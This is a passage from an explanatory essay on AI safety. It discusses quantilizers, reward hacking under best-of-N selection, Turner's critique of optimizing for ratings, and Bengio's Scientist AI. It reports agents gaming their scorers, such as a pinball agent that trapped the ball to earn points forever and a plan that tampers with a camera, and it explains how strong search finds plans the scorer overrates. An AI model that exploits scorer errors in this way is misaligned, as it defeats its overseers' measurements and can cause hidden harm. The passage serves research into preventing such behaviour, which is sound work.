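| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

Stricter selection helps at first, but between the last two rows the possible harm grows much faster than the score. To choose q well, the owners would need to estimate k, the harm they have failed to measure.

Carey proves that no other strategy has a better guarantee under these assumptions. But if hidden harms and hidden benefits can both be unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee. Ordinary plans might include terrible harms offset by equally large benefits, and the quantilizer might keep the harms and discard the benefits.

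A penalty for unusual plans doesn't give the same protection. *When to use quantilization* explains that a planner that maximises its score minus such a penalty still settles on a single plan, which might contain all the hidden harm. The bound depends on random choice. Picking the best of 100 plans drawn at random from the ordinary distribution also makes any plan at most 100 times as likely. The cross-entropy method loses this protection because each round moves the distribution towards the plans that scored best in the previous round.

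The bound also weakens when a quantilizer makes repeated choices. In the earlier example, tampering takes a particular sequence of six commands, and a random plan tampers one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses whole plans with q = 0.1 raises this to at most ten in a million. If it instead chooses each command separately with q = 0.1, the probability of each of the six commands can rise from 10% to 100%, so the whole sequence can become certain. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

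Carey tested quantilizers on three modified games, including a pinball game in which a score-maximising agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to earn points forever. Quantilizers did better than score-maximising agents in all three games. They did clearly better than imitating people in only one game, and somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a limited set of recorded games and copied the best ones imperfectly.

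Other researchers have tried softer selection rules, which usually choose a high-scoring option but not always the top one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of selection methods, true reward must rise and then fall as selection gets stronger, and it gives a method for finding the best strength. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls softer selection a "modest mitigation" for robot controllers, and found that no single strength was best on both of its measures under every kind of scorer error.

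### Agents that do not search for high ratings

A quantilizer still searches for plans that its scorer rates highly, but less intensively. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that designers should avoid having one part of a system search for plans that another part will rate highly, because the first part then benefits from finding plans that the second overrates. Improving the scorer reduces these errors, but a stronger search finds more of those that remain. Turner would prefer an agent that cares about the diamond itself. It would still evaluate plans, but it would have no reason to look for ones it would overrate, because they wouldn't help it achieve what it cares about.

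One reply is that good motives do not prevent the optimizer's curse. An agent that sincerely wants to protect the diamond and compares a million plans will still tend to choose one that it overrates. Turner's side can answer that the agent could instead consider a few plans drawn from its experience and distrust any that look too good. Spieler and Behnke's results fit this answer, since their planner searched lightly and exploited its predictor very little.

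The harder objection is that nobody knows how to train an agent to care about the diamond rather than signs of it. If people reward the agent for good footage, it may learn to care about either. Turner identifies what is wrong with the vault's planner but doesn't supply a replacement.

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic system called *Scientist AI*, which would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system could help researchers, or block another AI's actions when the estimated risk of harm is too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

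A system gains nothing from putting a screen in front of a camera if training rewards only accurate answers and the system doesn't choose answers for their effects on the world. Its answers must still describe the diamond rather than what the camera will record, so it needs something like a direct translator.

Its answers could also become part of an agent. Suppose a Scientist AI misjudges one plan in 10,000, giving it a 99.9% chance of keeping the diamond safe when it would really fail. Its estimates for all other plans are correct, and the highest of these is 95%. If engineers ask about ten plans of their own, the chance that they include a misjudged one is about 0.1%. If a program asks about 100,000 plans and carries out the one with the highest probability, the chance is about 99.995%. The program and the Scientist AI together form a planner that will almost certainly choose a plan that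 fails.
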